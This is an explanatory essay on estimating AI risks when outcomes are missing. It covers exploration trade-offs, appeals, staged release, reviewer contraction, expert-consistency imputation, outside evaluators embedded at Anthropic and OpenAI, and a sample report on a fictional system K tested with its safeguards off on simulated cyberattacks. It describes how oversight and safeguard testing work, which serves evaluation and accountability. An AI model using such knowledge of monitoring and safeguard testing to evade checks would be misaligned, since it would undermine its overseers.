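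Suppose c is 0.8 and a developer is considering a new group of users. Half of such groups succeed 95% of the time and half succeed 55% of the time, so the average success rate is 75% and each request loses 0.05 on average. A trial of 20 requests therefore loses 1 unit on average, but it will nearly always show which kind of group this is. If the group has the higher success rate, each later request gains 0.15 on average. There is an even chance of that, so the expected gain from the trial exceeds the expected loss if the group will make more than about 13 further requests.

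Wei shows that in the simplest case, where applicants are indistinguishable, the best policy is a threshold that rises as outcomes accumulate. This policy is more lenient early on because an early result can improve many later decisions.

Now suppose a failure does 999 times as much damage as a success does good, so c is 0.999. Neither kind of group would then be worth admitting. No likely result of the trial would change the decision, so the trial would only do harm.

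Exploration is also unacceptable if a single failure could be catastrophic. If one in 1,000 harmful answers led to $1 billion of damage, sending the 40 harmful answers in the sample would cause an average of $40 million of damage a month. Nobody would have good data for estimating the one-in-1,000 rate.

The developer can then replace exploration with methods that never release the dangerous output. Experts can grade drafts inside a sealed environment, or attempt the dangerous task themselves with a harmless substitute for its most hazardous part. The developer can also limit exploration to requests whose worst outcome is tolerable, and report that the estimate excludes all other requests.

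### Checking a simulation against known cases

Simulations are safer, but they may not match reality. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that more factors cause results to vary as tests expand from a single model to a system of interacting agents.

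Evaluators can partly measure a simulation's error by running it on cases whose real outcomes they know. Suppose they simulate 1,000 allowed requests and the simulation produces harm in 2%, while the records show harm in 5%. The simulation is missing more than half of the harm, even on allowed requests. A close match would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the simulation is accurate for refused requests, which may be dangerous in other ways.

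### Appeals and the cases that nobody appeals

Appeals let the people affected point out errors. Suppose users appeal 200 of the 8,000 refusals, and a retest finds that 190 of those requests were harmless. Without further assumptions, this shows only that between 190 and 7,990 of the refusals were wrong. The 95% error rate among appealed refusals can't be applied to all refusals, because users with a legitimate purpose are more likely to appeal.

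*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) describes the same problem at the European Court of Human Rights, where a party can ask the Grand Chamber to reconsider a decision by a seven-judge Chamber. The cases that reach the Grand Chamber are not a random subset, and whether a party asks may depend on the outcome. Nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have decided the other cases.

With little work, a developer can check the refusals that nobody appealed by retesting a random sample of them. Appeals are useful even without that sample, because each successful one corrects an error and a cluster of them on one subject can reveal a faulty filter. A retest should use new tasks or a new reviewer, because an appeal adds no evidence if the first reviewer repeats the same judgement.

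### Widening access in stages

A developer can also admit users in stages and set a rule for stopping. Suppose the first stage allows 1,000 uses, and the developer stops the release if two serious incidents occur. If the true rate is 5 incidents in 1,000 uses, the rule has a 96% chance of stopping the release. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is only about 0.5%. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 26%, so passing this stage does not show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

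The rule limits the damage only if someone notices incidents quickly. With 1,000 uses a day and 5 incidents per 1,000 uses, a week's delay would allow about 35 more incidents. Each stage should therefore last longer than it usually takes to notice an incident.

The developer should write down the stopping rule and who can enforce it before the first stage. Otherwise, someone who wants to proceed can explain away each incident. Passing one stage provides no evidence about groups that join only in the next. If the developer admits similar users in random order, those still waiting serve as a comparison group.

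### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers step by step

If some reviewers allow cases that others would refuse, the allowed cases already provide some evidence about the refused ones. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences between reviewers to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers.

Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 access applications to two reviewers, 1,000 each. Ana approves 900, and 90 of those users later misuse the system. Ben approves 700, and 45 of those users later misuse it. The company wants to know whether a risk-scoring program would do better than Ben.

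1. Take Ana's 900 approvals, because she is the more lenient reviewer and the company knows how all 900 turned out.
2. Have the program rank them by risk.
3. Remove the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700, the number Ben approved.
4. Count the users who misused the system among those 700. Suppose there are 21.
5. Divide by all 1,000 applications. The result is 2.1%, compared with 4.5% for Ben.

Random assignment makes this comparison fair, because Ana's applicants differ from Ben's only by chance. It remains fair even if the reviewers consider information that the program lacks. The gap of 2.4 points is about three standard errors, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

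The program on its own might have approved some of the 100 people Ana refused. If it would have approved 20 of them, its 700 approvals would consist of those 20 and 680 of Ana's. Even if all 20 misused the system, the misuse rate would be at most 4.1%, still below Ben's. With 30 such people, the maximum would be 5.1%, and the company could no longer be sure that the program was better.

Contraction also cannot evaluate a rule more lenient than Ana's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic and notes that it relies on near-random assignment. If senior reviewers get the difficult applications, Ana may approve more people only because her applications are easier. A company can avoid this by assigning applications to reviewers at random. This costs almost nothing, and no applicant faces a more lenient decision than they might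 already have received.

### When every expert refuses

Contraction doesn't work if all reviewers refuse the same cases, and neither do standard statistical corrections. These corrections weight each observed case by 1/p, where p is the chance that a case of that kind gets approved. If reviewers never approve a kind of case, there are no observed cases of that kind to weight, just as there are none from a group left out of a limited release.

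De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that this happens often under selective labels, even if the records contain everything the experts knew. Experts are most consistent about the cases they find easy, so the cases they confidently refuse never produce an outcome. For example, someone arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. An algorithm trained on released defendants has to extrapolate to such people and may do so badly.

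Their remedy treats agreement among experts as evidence. The analyst trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. Where the predicted chance of approval is below a small limit, such as 5%, the analyst assumes that the experts were right and enters their judgement as the outcome. The analyst can then apply ordinary weighting to the remaining cases.

The researchers tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Call workers had decided which cases to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. The added judgements did not change overall accuracy, probably because workers confidently dismissed few calls. In an altered version of the data with many confident dismissals, a model trained only on investigated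 calls did poorly, but this showed only when the test included the dismissed calls.

The altered data were built on the assumption that every dismissed call was harmless, which made the experts automatically right. The experiment therefore shows how badly a model can extrapolate, but not that agreement among experts is reliable. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave biases that experts share to future work, and their method does not account for information that experts saw but the records omit.

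*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* compared several ways of filling in missing bail outcomes and found that switching between them changed the predictions more than switching between types of model. Analysts who fill in missing outcomes should therefore show results under several assumptions about those outcomes.

Expert agreement can also make exploration safer. Suppose experts consistently judge 500 of the 8,000 refused requests dangerous. The developer counts those as harmful and samples 400 of the other 7,500. If 16 of the 400 are harmful, the developer estimates that 300 of the 7,500 are harmful, and the total is again 800. The margin of error shrinks from about 240 to about 145, and the sample contains 16 harmful requests instead of 40. But the estimate depends on the experts being right about all 500, so the experts should check some of those requests in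 a sealed environment.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Some missing results already exist inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work within the companies. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

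Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding that evaluators have control over their own findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

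On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio began in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

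OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic, including details from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

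| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo can ask to speak to others |
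| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but redactions in categories set beforehand | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to the September promise, but OpenAI's programme is narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none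 could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and the evaluators' open letter asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with that company. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

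### What evaluators can recover from inside a company

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave them two days on site. They noticed gaps in the transcripts that someone reading a finished report from outside could not have found, and their access grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. There was so much material that they still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

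METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic, which ended before its embedded work produced any report, also used results that were not public. A system card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. Infobae reports that METR estimated 1.9 times on the same company index, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed its higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. The difference is well within the interval, but the models missing from the system card's figure were the newest ones rather than a random selection.

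The same access let METR question one of Anthropic's internal warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of the reasoning behind METR's acceleration study. In a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details could help others speed up too. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* includes a table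 of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than not being told about the omissions.

Apollo's terms create a similar gap. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that information is missing.

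With enough access, embedded evaluators can count unpublished tests, check how runs ended, compare versions and find out which activity went unmonitored. But they cannot observe what barred users would have done, or how a system behaves in situations nobody has created. Investigating these requires exploration, simulation or staged access, any of which an embedded evaluator could supervise.

### A model report

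An evaluation report should show what the test restrictions excluded without revealing anything dangerous. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state what a test is for and which users it represents, such as typical customers, specialists or attackers. AISI summarises the institute's position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means evaluators withhold details such as hazardous datasets and methods for defeating safeguards.

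The following example meets both requests and adds the information needed to calculate a range. It describes a fictional test of a system called K.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many of 50 simulated attacks on company networks could a well-funded attacker complete with K if its safeguards failed? |
| Version and date | K 4.1, helpful-only, with classifiers off, tested from 1 to 26 March |
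| Tasks left out | 10 of the 50, because they require industrial equipment |
| Budget and curve | One attempt per task, up to 50 million tokens; 8 successes by 25 million and 12 by 50 million, so the curve was still rising |
| How the runs ended | 12 successes, 16 failures and 12 out of tokens; 3 crashed runs repeated and counted once |
| Who was excluded | Outside evaluators, who had no access to this version |
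| Result | A range: at least 12 of the 50 attacks, and at most 34 if every unfinished or untested attack would have succeeded |
| Withheld | Details of the software flaws K exploited |
| Retest | By 1 September, or earlier if the model, its tools or the available budget changes |

The EU Code of Practice would also require random samples of inputs and outputs, and a comparison with results when the product's safeguards are turned on. Neither would replace the row on how runs ended, because five samples might not include an unfinished run. That row is also safe to publish, because knowing how many runs used up their budget would not help an attacker.

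The range accounts for missing results but not for chance variation between attempts. If the developer runs each task several times, the report should give that variation separately.

Suppose the developer of K had summarised these results as follows:

> K cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Even without safeguards, it failed 70% of the tests.

The 12 successes contradict "cannot", at least for simulated networks, and the 70% includes 12 runs that ended while K was still working. The results support this statement instead:

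Without safeguards, K completed 12 of 40 simulated attacks, using up to 50 million tokens on each. Another 12 attempts ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might have raised the total to as many as 24. The developer did not test ten attacks on industrial equipment. The results do not show how often customers would attempt such attacks, or how well K's safeguards would stop them.

The second version is longer, but an official can act on it. If extra security applies once K completes 10 of the 50 attacks, K has already reached that threshold. If the threshold is 25, the developer should first continue the 12 unfinished runs. If two or fewer of them succeed, K could not reach 25 even by completing all ten untested attacks. If three or more succeed, the developer will have to build the industrial tests to find out whether K reaches 25.
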